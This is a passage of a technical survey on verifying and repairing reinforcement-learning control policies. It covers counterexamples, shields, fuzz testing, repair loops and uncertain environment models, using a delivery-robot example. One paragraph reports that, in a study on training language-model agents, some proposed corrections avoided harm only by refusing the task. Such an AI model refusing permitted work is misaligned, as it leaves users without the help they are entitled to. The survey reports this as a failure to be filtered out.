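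A counterexample here is an initial state from which the policy causes harm. To repair the policy, the program first retrains the critic until it gives a negative value to every known counterexample. It then changes the policy's weights to maximise reward while keeping the critic's value for each of these states at or above zero. The critic's values may be wrong for the changed policy, so the program simulates runs from these states and repeats both steps if any run still fails. Once none fail, it searches for new counterexamples.

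If the search for counterexamples uses a verifier that finds one whenever one exists, a policy that passes is safe in the model. A policy that has only passed tests may still be unsafe.

Boetius and Leue assume that each action has only one possible outcome, so an initial state is either safe or unsafe under a given policy. This doesn't fit the delivery robot, which has one initial state and some risk of falling under every policy. A probabilistic version would need a critic that estimates the probability of unsafe behavior and a constraint that keeps this estimate below the bound. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works in practice.

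### Demonstrations of safe behaviour

A penalty discourages a bad action but does not show the agent what to do instead. For example, the robot on the ramp has to both charge its battery and brake. If it only learns to charge from the penalties, it coasts down the ramp and falls again. A successful demonstration includes both charging and braking.

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to generate such demonstrations automatically. A program first searches for any sequence of actions that completes the task, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The places where it backs up are useful for testing because both safe and unsafe continuations exist nearby. Fuzzing then produces more demonstrations by randomly changing and combining successful action sequences and keeping the new sequences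 that earn a high reward or reach new states.

To test a policy, the program replays the actions that lead to one of these dangerous places and then lets the policy take over. If the policy fails, that place becomes a repair state, which is the counterexample. The program collects safe demonstrations from nearby and retrains the network on a mixture of these and the policy's own experience. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to half to avoid a sudden change in the training data. Tappler and colleagues then rerun the safety tests and repeat the repair if necessary.

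They tried this on two levels of the computer game Super Mario Bros. and on a grid with lava, with five training runs for each game experiment. On level 3, the first repair reduced the share of failed safety tests to nearly zero, but the agent earned little reward because it kept failing at a place the tests did not cover. A second repair with demonstrations from that place solved the problem. On level 4, the first repair made the policy less safe overall. After the second repair, only one test case still failed, and it did so in three of the five runs.

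On the lava grid, the repair reduced the share of failed tests to 0.62%. The text gives the original share as 16%, but the accompanying chart only goes up to about 3%, so the correct figure is probably 1.6%. In that case, the repair removed about 60% of the failures instead of 96%. Simply training for longer did not reduce the failures on the grid or on either level of the game, which is good evidence that the demonstrations caused the improvement.

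A shield can also provide demonstrations. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) run a learned controller alongside a safety controller that takes over when it predicts a violation in the next few steps. The safety controller's substituted actions become training examples for the learned controller. In the simplest version, this repeats until the safety controller no longer has to take over, up to a fixed number of rounds.

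Training on these examples may make the learned controller overly cautious, so Zhou and colleagues also look for the safe runs that the original controller was most likely to produce, and train on those. For the delivery robot, such a run would change the route but keep the usual choices afterwards. If the safety controller stays in place after retraining, it can still catch mistakes that the training missed. It also has to act less often, so it slows the system down less.

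### Work from 2026

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) comes close to a complete loop of counterexamples, learning and re-checking for systems whose state the agent cannot observe directly. The method learns a controller with a small, finite memory, and a model checker examines the chain that the controller induces. If the controller is too dangerous, the model checker returns a set of paths as a counterexample.

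The learner can use this set because any policy that permits every path in it would be unsafe with at least the set's total probability. An acceptable policy must therefore rule out at least one of the paths. For the delivery robot, the smallest counterexample is the path with short and fast, so an acceptable policy must change at least one of these choices. Changing one may not be enough, since short and slow still gives an unsafe probability of 0.108. The method returns a controller only after the controller passes the model check, and it may report failure instead. It learns finite-state controllers and does not adjust the weights of a neural network.

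*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. A verifier identifies what went wrong in a failed run, and the same model then proposes corrected versions. Some of these proposals were unsafe, and others avoided harm only by refusing the task, so the verifier scores every proposal before the model trains on the selected ones. This filtering removes many bad examples, but the method assigns no probabilities to failed runs, so the training does not aim at a safety bound.

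In other recent work, Kresse and colleagues argue that retraining changes a controller globally and may introduce new failures, so their method changes only selected cells.

None of the methods in this section finds minimal counterexamples in a neural policy's own induced chain, retrains the network on them, and then rebuilds the chain to check the result. Existing tools could do most of this. COOL-MC took 51 seconds to build and check the bridge policy's chain, so repeating this after each of ten rounds of retraining would add less than nine minutes. The engineer would also need a fast heuristic for finding the counterexamples and a way to turn them into training data that reflects how likely each failure is.

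## Whether repair ends and whether it creates new failures

Retraining usually takes more than one round. The engineer verifies the policy, extracts a counterexample, trains until the counterexample is gone, and verifies again. A sound verifier never passes a policy that violates the requirement in the model. If the loop uses a sound verifier and returns a policy that passed, that policy is safe in the model however crude the training was, because the verifier checked that exact policy. But the loop may never produce a policy that passes, because each round can reveal new counterexamples, some of which the training itself may have introduced.

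### Conditions under which the loop stops

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analysed this loop for networks that must give an acceptable output for every input in some set. A counterexample here is a single input with an unacceptable output, and probabilities play no part. Let θ stand for the network's weights, let J(θ) measure how badly the network does its job, and let f(θ, x) be a score that is negative when the output for input x is unacceptable. The full repair problem is:

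minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every input x

Repair usually has to satisfy infinitely many constraints, one for each possible input. The loop keeps only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far, solves that smaller problem, and uses the verifier to find the input with the lowest score. Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop stops, its result also solves the full problem. The final weights satisfy every constraint, and they are the best of all weights that satisfy the smaller set, so no other weights that satisfy every constraint can do better.

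Whether the loop stops depends on the model, the inputs and the kind of counterexample:

| Model | Inputs | Counterexample | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | bounded region with flat sides | worst violation | yes |
| Single neuron (ReLU or sigmoid) | box | worst violation, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | worst violation | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | worst violation | no |
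| Even a linear model | bounded | any violation | no |

The first two results hold because the worst violation is always at a corner of the input region. The region has finitely many corners, and once the loop has added the constraint for one, no violation can occur at that corner again.

Whether repair ends can depend on which counterexamples the verifier returns. For example, a model with a single weight θ outputs θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative. J(θ) is |θ|, so the loop makes θ as small as the constraints found so far allow. The right answer is θ = 1. If θ starts at 0, a verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, the loop sets θ to 1, and the next check passes. A verifier that returns any violation might instead return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each is a real violation because it is larger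 than θ, which the loop has raised only to the previous counterexample. The weight therefore approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

With unbounded inputs, repair may never end, even if each round removes the worst violation. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, removing a counterexample at x pushes the weight to x + 1 or beyond, and the verifier then finds another violation at a larger input. A weight of −1 would satisfy the requirement, but every round moves the weight further from it.

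The experiments by Boetius and colleagues are more encouraging than their theory. The loop stops reliably in practice, but they leave open why. Most available verifiers stop at the first violation they find. On an image classifier and a set of aircraft-control networks, repair with such a verifier was usually faster than repair with one that searched for the worst violation, although it often took more rounds. For linear models, the researchers avoid the loop by writing down a constraint for every corner and solving once. After this repair, 72% of the models in a database index met the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% and 30% for two tools that use the loop.

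### A repair that moves the risk to the corridor

Suppose the engineer retrains the delivery robot's network on its smallest counterexample, short followed by fast. The new network picks long at the start, as intended. But the same weights also determine its choice in the corridor, where it now picks hurry instead of careful. The old counterexample is gone, because the robot no longer goes straight from the start to the ledge. Every run now passes through the corridor, though, and the unsafe probability is 1 · 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10, still above the bound of 0.08. The change at the start lowered the risk by 0.095, and the change in the corridor raised it by 0.075.

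The old critical subsystem doesn't include the corridor, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. An engineer who updated only the start's row in the old chain would compute an unsafe probability of 0.025 and approve the policy. After changing any weights, the engineer therefore has to rebuild the whole chain and run the new network in every state it can reach. After an override, the engineer has to query the network only in newly reachable states.

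Testing studies also find that repairs leave failures behind. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) introduces CureFuzz, a program that searches for failing runs. After repairing several systems with the failures it had found, the researchers ran it again and detected 73% fewer faults. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares several such programs. Fine-tuning on failures found by the best one reduced detected crashes by 41.5%. The study also warns that fine-tuning may introduce regression faults, which are failures in cases the agent used to handle. As with other targeted searches, these counts do not give a probability of failure.

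Side effects can also keep the loop from stopping. If the next round trains only on the robot's new counterexample, the network might return to its original policy, choosing careful in the corridor and short at the start. The loop could then alternate between the original policy and the repaired one forever.

It cannot do so if every new policy must also avoid all the earlier counterexamples. The robot has only eight policies that always pick the same action in the same state, and four counterexamples rule out six of them:

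| Choices in the counterexample | Probability | Policies ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| short, fast | 0.10 | 2 |
| short, slow | 0.09 | 2 |
| long, hurry, fast | 0.10 | 1 |
| long, hurry, slow | 0.09 | 1 |

The remaining two policies pick long and careful, and both meet the bound. The loop therefore needs at most four repairs. The same argument works for any finite MDP, but the limit can be very large, since 100 states with two actions each allow about 10³⁰ policies. The argument also holds only if training always finds weights that avoid every earlier counterexample, which ordinary gradient training does not guarantee.

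### Debugging a policy until a verifier passes it

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, built a complete loop that does remember earlier failures:

1. Fuzzing runs the policy many times, with chance outcomes biased towards trouble, and collects the runs that end in failure.
2. Fault analysis finds the decisions responsible. A state is safe if some policy could avoid failure from there with certainty, and a fault is an action that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.
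3. Fault fixing changes the policy so that it picks a different action in every faulty state found so far.
4. When fuzzing finds no new faults, a verifier looks for any remaining unsafe run and sends it back to step 2.

The first two steps come from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, by Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues. Step 2 requires deciding whether individual states are safe, which can take a lot of computation. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) presents a faster algorithm that starts from an existing policy and changes it only where it finds unsafe states.

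The policies are sets of 20 decision trees that imitate neural networks. Each leaf holds a score for every action, and the policy adds up the scores from all the trees. To fix a set of faults, an optimiser looks for the smallest total change to the leaf scores. Any one state uses only one leaf per tree, so the optimiser can ignore most of the scores. In a neural network, any weight may affect the choice in any state, so this step would not apply directly.

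Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a safe policy if the state space is finite, some policy is safe from every initial state, and time and memory are unlimited. If no such policy exists, the verifier can repeatedly return the same unsafe run without any fault to fix, so their program stops when this happens.

The delivery robot is such a case because every policy carries some risk of a fall. None of its actions counts as a fault, so the loop would find nothing to repair. Cascioli and colleagues suggest a different definition for future work, in which a fault is an action that makes it impossible to keep the probability of failure within a bound. Picking short would then be a fault, because the risk after it is at least 0.108. But this definition, like a shield that limits single actions, would not flag any action of the robot that takes all 20 corners quickly.

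The loop produced a verified safe policy in 6 of 21 benchmark instances. In another 12, the policy became safer, but the verifier ran out of memory or reached its 12-hour limit per round. For eight of these 12 policies, none of the tested starting states was unsafe. For the other four, between 0.3% and 21.1% of starting states were still unsafe. Of the last three instances, one had no safe policy, and in the other two the optimiser ran out of time or fault analysis ran out of memory. In one logistics task that was successfully repaired, the optimiser alone took 45 hours.

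Side effects helped in these experiments. Cascioli and colleagues also fixed the same faults by adding trees that affected only the exact faulty states. In a delivery task with 11,349 faults, the original policy was unsafe from every tested starting state. The extra trees reduced the share of unsafe starting states to 95.3%, while changing the leaf scores reduced it to 1.2% because the corrections carried over to similar states. This is good evidence against relying on a list of exceptions when a policy has thousands of related mistakes.

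VESPA, from König and colleagues, also verifies the policy after every round of fine-tuning. It traces each counterexample back to an earlier region of states and starts half of the training episodes there. It keeps the new policy only if its verification result is good enough compared with the old policy's. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps, the loop reached a full proof in 53 of 60 runs. The same loop without counterexamples did so in 46, so repeated training and checking accounted for much of the success.

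On CartPole, the average number of steps verified as safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with counterexamples and at least 85.2 without them. No run reached the full 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The acceptance rule also doesn't prevent every side effect. In the valley task, it requires a larger share of starting regions to be provably successful, so a new policy can lose provable success in some regions as long as it gains it in more.

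### Protecting behaviour that was already safe

*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) presents ISAR, a repair method that treats the loss of any verified region as unacceptable. ISAR divides the starting states into small regions and uses a verifier to identify those from which the policy provably succeeds. It then repairs the failing regions one at a time by randomly changing the policy's weights, and rejects any change that causes a failure from a sampled state in a protected region. At the end, it verifies all the regions again.

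ISAR was tested on an underwater vehicle that must stay within a range of distances from a pipe, and on a car in a version of the valley task with a limit of 110 steps. It lost no verified region in either task. It repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the vehicle and 23.5% for the car, counting a region as repaired if none of 100 sampled starts failed. For the car, one reinforcement-learning method repaired 23.9% of the failing regions but lost 89.1% of the verified ones.

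When Lu and colleagues removed the safeguards from ISAR, it broke 9 verified regions for the vehicle and 29 for the car. The safeguards increased the vehicle's repair time from 27 to 1,560 seconds. Verification took far longer, averaging 360 seconds for each of the vehicle's 2,000 regions, or about 200 hours of computing for one complete check. Because ISAR checks only samples during repair, a protected region could still fail the final verification, although this did not happen in their tests.

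A shield that predicts badly can also create failures. One that Lu and colleagues tested on the underwater vehicle caused failures from 4.9% of the sampled starts where the network had succeeded by itself.

Another approach is to prove in advance that a range of weights is safe. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts with a safe policy that has to learn a new task without becoming unsafe in the old one. It lists the unsafe actions in every state and computes an interval for each weight. If every weight is within its interval, the network picks a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. After each training step, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint.

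The proof uses the probabilities that the network gives to actions. If a state has k safe actions, their total probability must exceed k/(k + 1) for every network in the box. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions, a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one, and a deployed policy that always takes its most probable action. The starting policy must also already pass the test, so the method can't repair an unsafe policy, but it could protect a repaired one during later training.

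Anisimov and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on a frozen-lake task where the holes had moved. Both policies learned the new layout perfectly. Back on the old layout, the fine-tuned policy avoided the holes in only 10% of episodes on average, while the protected policy always avoided them. A policy trained with a third method, which only penalises changes to important weights, avoided them in 60%.

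Engineers can also limit a repair to one part of the state space. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a verified controller that encounters a new obstacle. The controller's original safety proof is a barrier certificate, a function that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. At each step of a run, the function's next value is at most λ times its current value, with λ between 0 and 1. The value therefore stays at or below zero throughout the run, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

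The method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate, then the policy as well, and if that fails, it retrains both. Extra conditions at the edge of the box ensure that runs entering or leaving it remain safe.

The method restored safety for all five obstacles in each of four control tasks. Retraining everything succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the tasks and otherwise exceeded the two-hour limit. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times is therefore based on just three comparisons, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5. The many time-outs are stronger evidence for local repair than this average. Boxes that were too small made repair impossible in two of the tasks, and large ones made it much slower.

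### Guarantees for a probability bound

All of these guarantees, like ReachECO's, concern worst-case safety. Fewer results cover a probability bound such as 0.08. Zhou and Li's loop and greedy repair both give probabilistic guarantees, but neither trains a neural network, and Ji and Filieri's convergence claim has little relevance to neural networks.

Anisimov and colleagues discuss SPoRt, a method that limits the probability of a violation after an update. The new policy may pick any action at most α times as often as the old one did, so a path with T decisions can become at most α^T times as likely. The probability of a violation within T decisions can grow by at most the same factor. If α is 1.1 and the old policy's probability of violation was 0.01, the new probability is at most 0.067 over 20 decisions. Over 50 decisions, the limit exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee.

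The box of safe weights could give a better guarantee for the delivery robot if the engineer changed what counts as unsafe. The original definition forbids any action that might cause harm in the next step, which leaves no safe action on the ledge. If the engineer forbids only the actions "short" and "hurry", and a repaired network assigns probabilities well above one half to "long" and "careful", the proof still works and every network in the box picks "long" and "careful". The unsafe probability is then at most 0.025, whatever the network does on the ledge, so the engineer could continue training inside the box without rebuilding the chain. Anisimov and colleagues do not test this use, and in a large model the box might be too small for the network to learn much.

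### What repair costs in reward

| Study | Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascioli and colleagues | Stacking blocks, version 1 | runs that reach the goal | 92.0% | 77.7% |
| Cascioli and colleagues | Stacking blocks, version 2 | runs that reach the goal | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| Cascioli and colleagues | Delivery task with 11,349 faults | runs that reach the goal | 0% | 98.8% |
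| König and colleagues | Car in a valley | average return | 84 | 92 |
| König and colleagues | CartPole | average return | 496 | 423 |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Frozen lake, old layout | average reward | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Collecting apples, old layout | average reward | 1.96 | 0.91 |

Repair tends to increase reward when failures had prevented the policy from finishing its task. In the valley task, the requirement is to reach the goal, so a safer policy also succeeds more often. When a policy can avoid harm without finishing, repair can make it useless. For example, the repaired block-stacking policies often went in circles. Cascioli and colleagues call this the only exception to their finding that greater safety did not reduce performance, but in their delivery task, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 17.2% to 13.8%.

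Some of these losses have other causes. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the reward for collecting apples in the old layout to the same 0.91, so the safety constraint was not responsible. On CartPole, the return fell only to 477 when König and colleagues trained without counterexamples. They think a likely reason for the larger drop with counterexamples is that training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. Longer training episodes might therefore recover some of the lost return.

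Lv and colleagues found an average loss of 16.2% of the original policy's reward after five new obstacles. They also compared local repair with a shield over 200 runs. In one task with three obstacles, local repair took 95.7 seconds in total, with an average reward of 54.59. The shield took 573.2 seconds because it had to intervene repeatedly across runs, and its average reward was 51.30.

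## When the environment model is only approximate

Under the repaired policy, the delivery robot takes the long route, goes carefully through the corridor and falls in 2.5% of deliveries. This figure is based on a 0.05 probability of slipping in the corridor. If the real floor is wetter and the probability is 0.2, the robot falls in 10% of deliveries. This exceeds the 8% bound, even though the model checker's result is correct for the model it was given.

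### Where a model goes wrong

Engineers who estimate transition probabilities from data often have few observations for each state and action. The sepsis model has 717 states and 25 treatments, which gives up to about 17,900 combinations. Even if each of its roughly 17,000 patients contributed ten recorded decisions, there would be fewer than ten observations per combination on average.

A model can also treat different situations as the same state. Suppose the robot falls from the ledge with probability 0.4 if it came from the start, but always falls if it came from the corridor, where the ledge has no railing. The trained robot reaches the ledge from the start in 20% of runs and from the corridor in 4%. An engineer who counts its falls there estimates the probability of a fall as (0.2·0.4 + 0.04·1)/0.24 = 0.5, and the model gives the correct total risk, 0.12. But the repaired robot reaches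 the ledge only from the corridor, so its true risk is 0.05, twice the 0.025 in the model. More runs of the trained robot would not correct this error, because the estimate would stay close to 0.5.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes the same problem in networks that learn their own compressed description of the state. In its test maze, moving right is equally good in two cells, but moving up earns a large reward in one and a large penalty in the other. A network trained with PPO represented the two cells as the same state, so it could do no better than always move right, which earned a return of about 4.8. A network trained to distinguish the cells earned about 8.

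Some models give the policy information it won't have in practice. The bridge model assumes that each inspection rating matches the bridge's true condition. *COOL-MC* acknowledges that inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points and that routine inspections can miss internal corrosion. Modelling these errors would require data on how often ratings are wrong, which bridge authorities rarely have. The computed failure probability of 3.55% therefore applies only if the policy receives perfect ratings.

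Finally, the environment can change after the engineer has finished the model. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) warns that when a system's parameters drift, the properties proved in the model "become detached from reality".

### How small errors add up

The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the true slip probability is 0.06 and the model uses 0.05, the total variation is 0.01.

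Suppose that every transition distribution in the model is within e of the true one, and imagine running the model and the real system side by side. Two distributions within e of each other can share their random draws so that they produce the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. The same holds at the next step if the runs are still together, so they stay together for H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. Runs that stay together either both reach harm or both avoid it. The two H-step risks therefore differ by at most:

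1 − (1 − e)^H

For e = 0.01 and H = 20, the bound is 0.18. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves the bound for Markov chains and shows that it is tight. For example, the error reaches the bound when the model has no risk of failure but the system fails with probability 0.01 at every step. Keeping the error over 20 steps below 0.01 requires an e of about 0.0005.

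The bridge policy makes one decision a year for 20 years. If each distribution in its model were off by 0.01, the true failure probability could be between 0 and about 0.22.

The bound is usually far too pessimistic, because it treats every error as the difference between harm and safety. The reasoning behind the visit-weighted identity gives the exact error for a fixed policy:

true risk − model risk = Σ N(s) · Σ [P_true(s, s′) − P_model(s, s′)] · x(s′)

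The outer sum is over states and the inner sum is over next states. N(s) is the expected number of visits to s in the real system, and x(s′) is the unsafe probability from s′ in the model. For the repaired robot, moving 0.01 of probability towards the ledge adds 0.005 to the risk if it happens in the corridor and 0.00475 at the start. Raising the chance of a fall on the ledge by 0.01 adds only 0.0005, because the robot reaches the ledge in 5% of runs. An engineer with limited time should test the route and the corridor first.

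### What the robot's trials can show

If the fall probability on the ledge is exactly 0.5 and the long route always leads to the corridor, the repaired robot's risk is half its slip probability in the corridor. The robot therefore meets the bound of 0.08 only if its slip probability there is at most 0.16.

The model's slip probability of 0.05 could come from one slip in 20 trials or from five in 100. The exact 95% confidence interval for one slip in 20 extends to 0.249. If the true probability were that high, only 2.5% of 20-trial experiments would produce one slip or none.

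The same calculation applies to the original violation. The smallest counterexample is the path from the start to the ledge and then to a fall. Its probability exceeds 0.08 only if the short route leads onto the ledge with probability above 0.16.

| Claim | Slips observed | 95% interval | Risk at the unfavourable end | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair meets the bound | 1 in 20 (corridor) | 0.001–0.249 | 0.124 | no |
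| The repair meets the bound | 5 in 100 (corridor) | 0.016–0.113 | 0.056 | yes |
| The trained policy violates the bound | 20 in 100 (short route) | 0.127–0.292 | 0.063 | no |
| The trained policy violates the bound | 100 in 500 (short route) | 0.166–0.238 | 0.083 | yes |

Confirming the violation takes more trials here than certifying the repair, because the path's risk of 0.10 is close to the bound, while the repaired policy's 0.025 is far below it. But to confirm the violation, the engineer needs accurate probabilities only inside the counterexample, since nothing that happens in the corridor can make the direct path less likely. Certifying the repair requires accurate probabilities everywhere the repaired policy can go, including for transitions that the model leaves out.

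The trained robot's own records are a poor source for the second task. The robot never takes the long route, so they contain no evidence that this route always leads to the corridor. If 100 new trials of the long route produced no slips onto the ledge, the upper limit for the probability of a slip would be 0.036. Together with the 0.113 for the corridor, this would give a risk of 0.073. The repair would still pass, but with most of its safety margin lost.

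### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval MDP can represent this uncertainty by giving each transition probability a range. Bacci and Parker used one to cover a network's random choices, but the intervals can also describe an uncertain environment. The model checker works backwards from the unsafe states and gives the riskiest next states as much probability as their intervals allow. If the resulting probability of reaching an unsafe state is within the safety bound, the policy is safe in every environment that fits the intervals. If even the lowest possible value is above the bound, the policy violates it in all of them. Otherwise, more data is needed to narrow the intervals.

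A robust MDP generalizes this model by allowing any set of distributions in place of the intervals. In the usual version, the worst case may use different probabilities on each visit to a state, so the result also covers a floor whose wetness changes over time, as long as the probabilities stay within the range.

Suppose the fall probability on the ledge is also an estimate. Ten falls in 20 trials give an upper limit of 0.728. Multiplying this by the 0.113 for the corridor gives a worst-case risk of 0.082, and the repair narrowly fails. Fifty falls in 100 trials reduce the upper limit to 0.602 and the worst-case risk to 0.068.

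Each of these upper limits is too low with probability at most 2.5%, so both hold with probability at least 95%. Larger models need a higher confidence level for each interval. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, explain that if every interval has the same confidence as the overall claim, at least one is much more likely to be wrong, so they divide the permitted error probability among the intervals.

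For the bridge policy, this correction takes little work, but the sampling requires many trials. The policy's chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all the transition probabilities to within 0.01 at once takes about 80,000 trials per state, or about 2.2 billion in total. Estimating a single probability to the same accuracy takes 18,445 trials.

A factored model, which has a separate, smaller transition table for each part of the state, can need far less data. If the three bridges deteriorate independently, the engineer needs only one distribution for each combination of bridge, condition grade and maintenance type, or 3·10·4 = 120 distributions. The same calculation then gives about 6.5 million trials. Real bridges cannot supply that many either, but a detailed physical simulator might.

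*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) turns such estimates into a guarantee. If the learned set of models contains the true one with probability at least 1 − β, then the computed policy performs at least as well in reality as its worst-case value in the set, with at least the same probability. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the remaining gap between the estimate and the truth.

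For continuous systems, the intervals must also cover the differences between states in the same region. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) builds such an interval MDP and proves that its PCTL guarantees also hold for the original system. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) obtains the same kind of lower bound on the success probability from a factored model.

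*DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for systems with unknown dynamics. The tool counts every run that leaves the modelled area as a failure, so unmodelled regions can only make the result more pessimistic. A hand-made model usually makes the result more optimistic, because the computed risk omits dangers that nobody modelled.

These methods compute their own policies, which choose one action per region. A neural network may choose different actions within a region, so checking the network would require either intervals that cover all of those actions or a simpler copy of it.

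### Policies distilled into learned models

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn an environment model and a simpler copy of a trained policy together. They run the trained policy in a continuous environment whose dynamics are unknown. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, turns each state into a short string of bits. These strings are the states of a small latent MDP. Some bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe", so the encoder cannot merge safe and unsafe states. Training also produces the transition probabilities between strings, along with a distilled policy that chooses actions from the bits alone.

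The quality of the model depends on its transition loss L. This is the average total variation between the real and the predicted distribution of the next bit string, over the states that the distilled policy visits. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez prove that the discounted probability of harm in the latent model differs from the real one, on average over those states, by at most:

γ·L / (1 − γ)

Running the distilled policy for about 33,400 steps gives an upper estimate of the loss L to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, however complicated the environment is. In the experiments, most of these estimates were between 0.2 and 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8 on the difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1.

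*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) improves the training method and reports these results for γ = 0.99. The fourth column multiplies each loss by 99.

| Task | Latent states | Upper bound on L | Resulting bound on the error | Discounted failure value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
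| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

None of these bounds constrains the true failure probability. A useful guarantee would need a loss of about 0.0001, which would limit the error to 0.01.

The models may still be much more accurate than the bounds guarantee, because the estimate of L is high whenever the next state is hard to predict, even if the model has the probabilities exactly right. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin toss would score 0.5. These results therefore don't establish whether the models are accurate.

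The failure values are also discounted. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps is weighted by only 0.37, so a failure value can be well below the actual failure probability that a PCTL requirement limits. The guarantee applies only to the distilled policy, so it doesn't cover the original network if an engineer deploys that instead.

Even a decision tree that closely copies a policy can choose differently from it in many runs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports that its decision trees disagree with the original networks in about 2% of decisions. At that rate, a run of 20 decisions averages 0.4 disagreements, so as many as 40% of runs could include at least one. The paper acknowledges that its models of the trees' leaves and the neighbouring agents are also approximate. Its results assume that agents start in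 uniformly random positions, so they do not cover clustered starts.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange et al.) is closer to repair, as it addresses how far a policy can move from the one that generated the data before the model becomes unreliable. It bounds the model's error for a new policy using data from the old one, but only if the new policy neither adds nor drops actions and multiplies each action's probability by less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, a probability of 0.5 can rise to about 0.505 at most. The guarantee therefore can't cover a single large override, such as switching the robot from the short route to the long one, though engineers could make many small changes and collect new data after each.

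### Counterexamples that exist only in the model

Merging states can introduce false dangers into a model as well as hide real ones. Suppose a model merges the dry entrance of a corridor and its wet far end into one state, and a robot always turns off just after the entrance. The model contains a path from the entrance to the ledge, but no real run can follow it. A counterexample that depends on such a path is called spurious.

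In ordinary software verification, one replay can expose the problem. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) runs each suspected failure in the original system model, marks it as spurious if the run does not reach an unsafe state, then excludes it and searches again. This leaves the cause in place, so a similar spurious failure may appear next. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes the more thorough remedy of splitting the merged state so that the false path disappears. In the example, the engineer would separate the entrance from the wet end.

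A probabilistic counterexample must be replayed many times, because its paths may be possible but less likely than the model predicts. Suppose the trained delivery robot makes 1,000 simulated deliveries and falls 120 times, 100 of them on the direct path over the ledge. The 95% interval for the probability of falling on that path has a lower end of 0.082, just above the bound, so the simulations confirm the counterexample. If only 10 of the 120 falls were on that path, the policy would still violate the bound, but the counterexample would be spurious and a repair based on it would change the wrong decision.

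Ji and Filieri's training simulator performs a weaker check. To accept a step from one box of states to another, it requires only that the records contain a transition between them. That transition can begin anywhere in the first box, not just where the previous step ended, so the simulator can join two recorded transitions into a run that could never happen.

Replay also requires a simulator that is more accurate than the model. In the sepsis and bridge studies, the policies were trained on the same MDP that the model checker used, so replaying a counterexample in that MDP would reproduce every error in the model. In any simulator, replay starts from dangers that the model already contains, so it cannot find the ones that the model omits.

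### Checking the model while the policy runs

Once the robot is in use, each trip through the corridor is a new test of the model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) presents monitors that compare a model's predictions with what happens and limit the probability of a false alarm however long they run. An ordinary significance test repeated after every delivery will eventually raise a false alarm.

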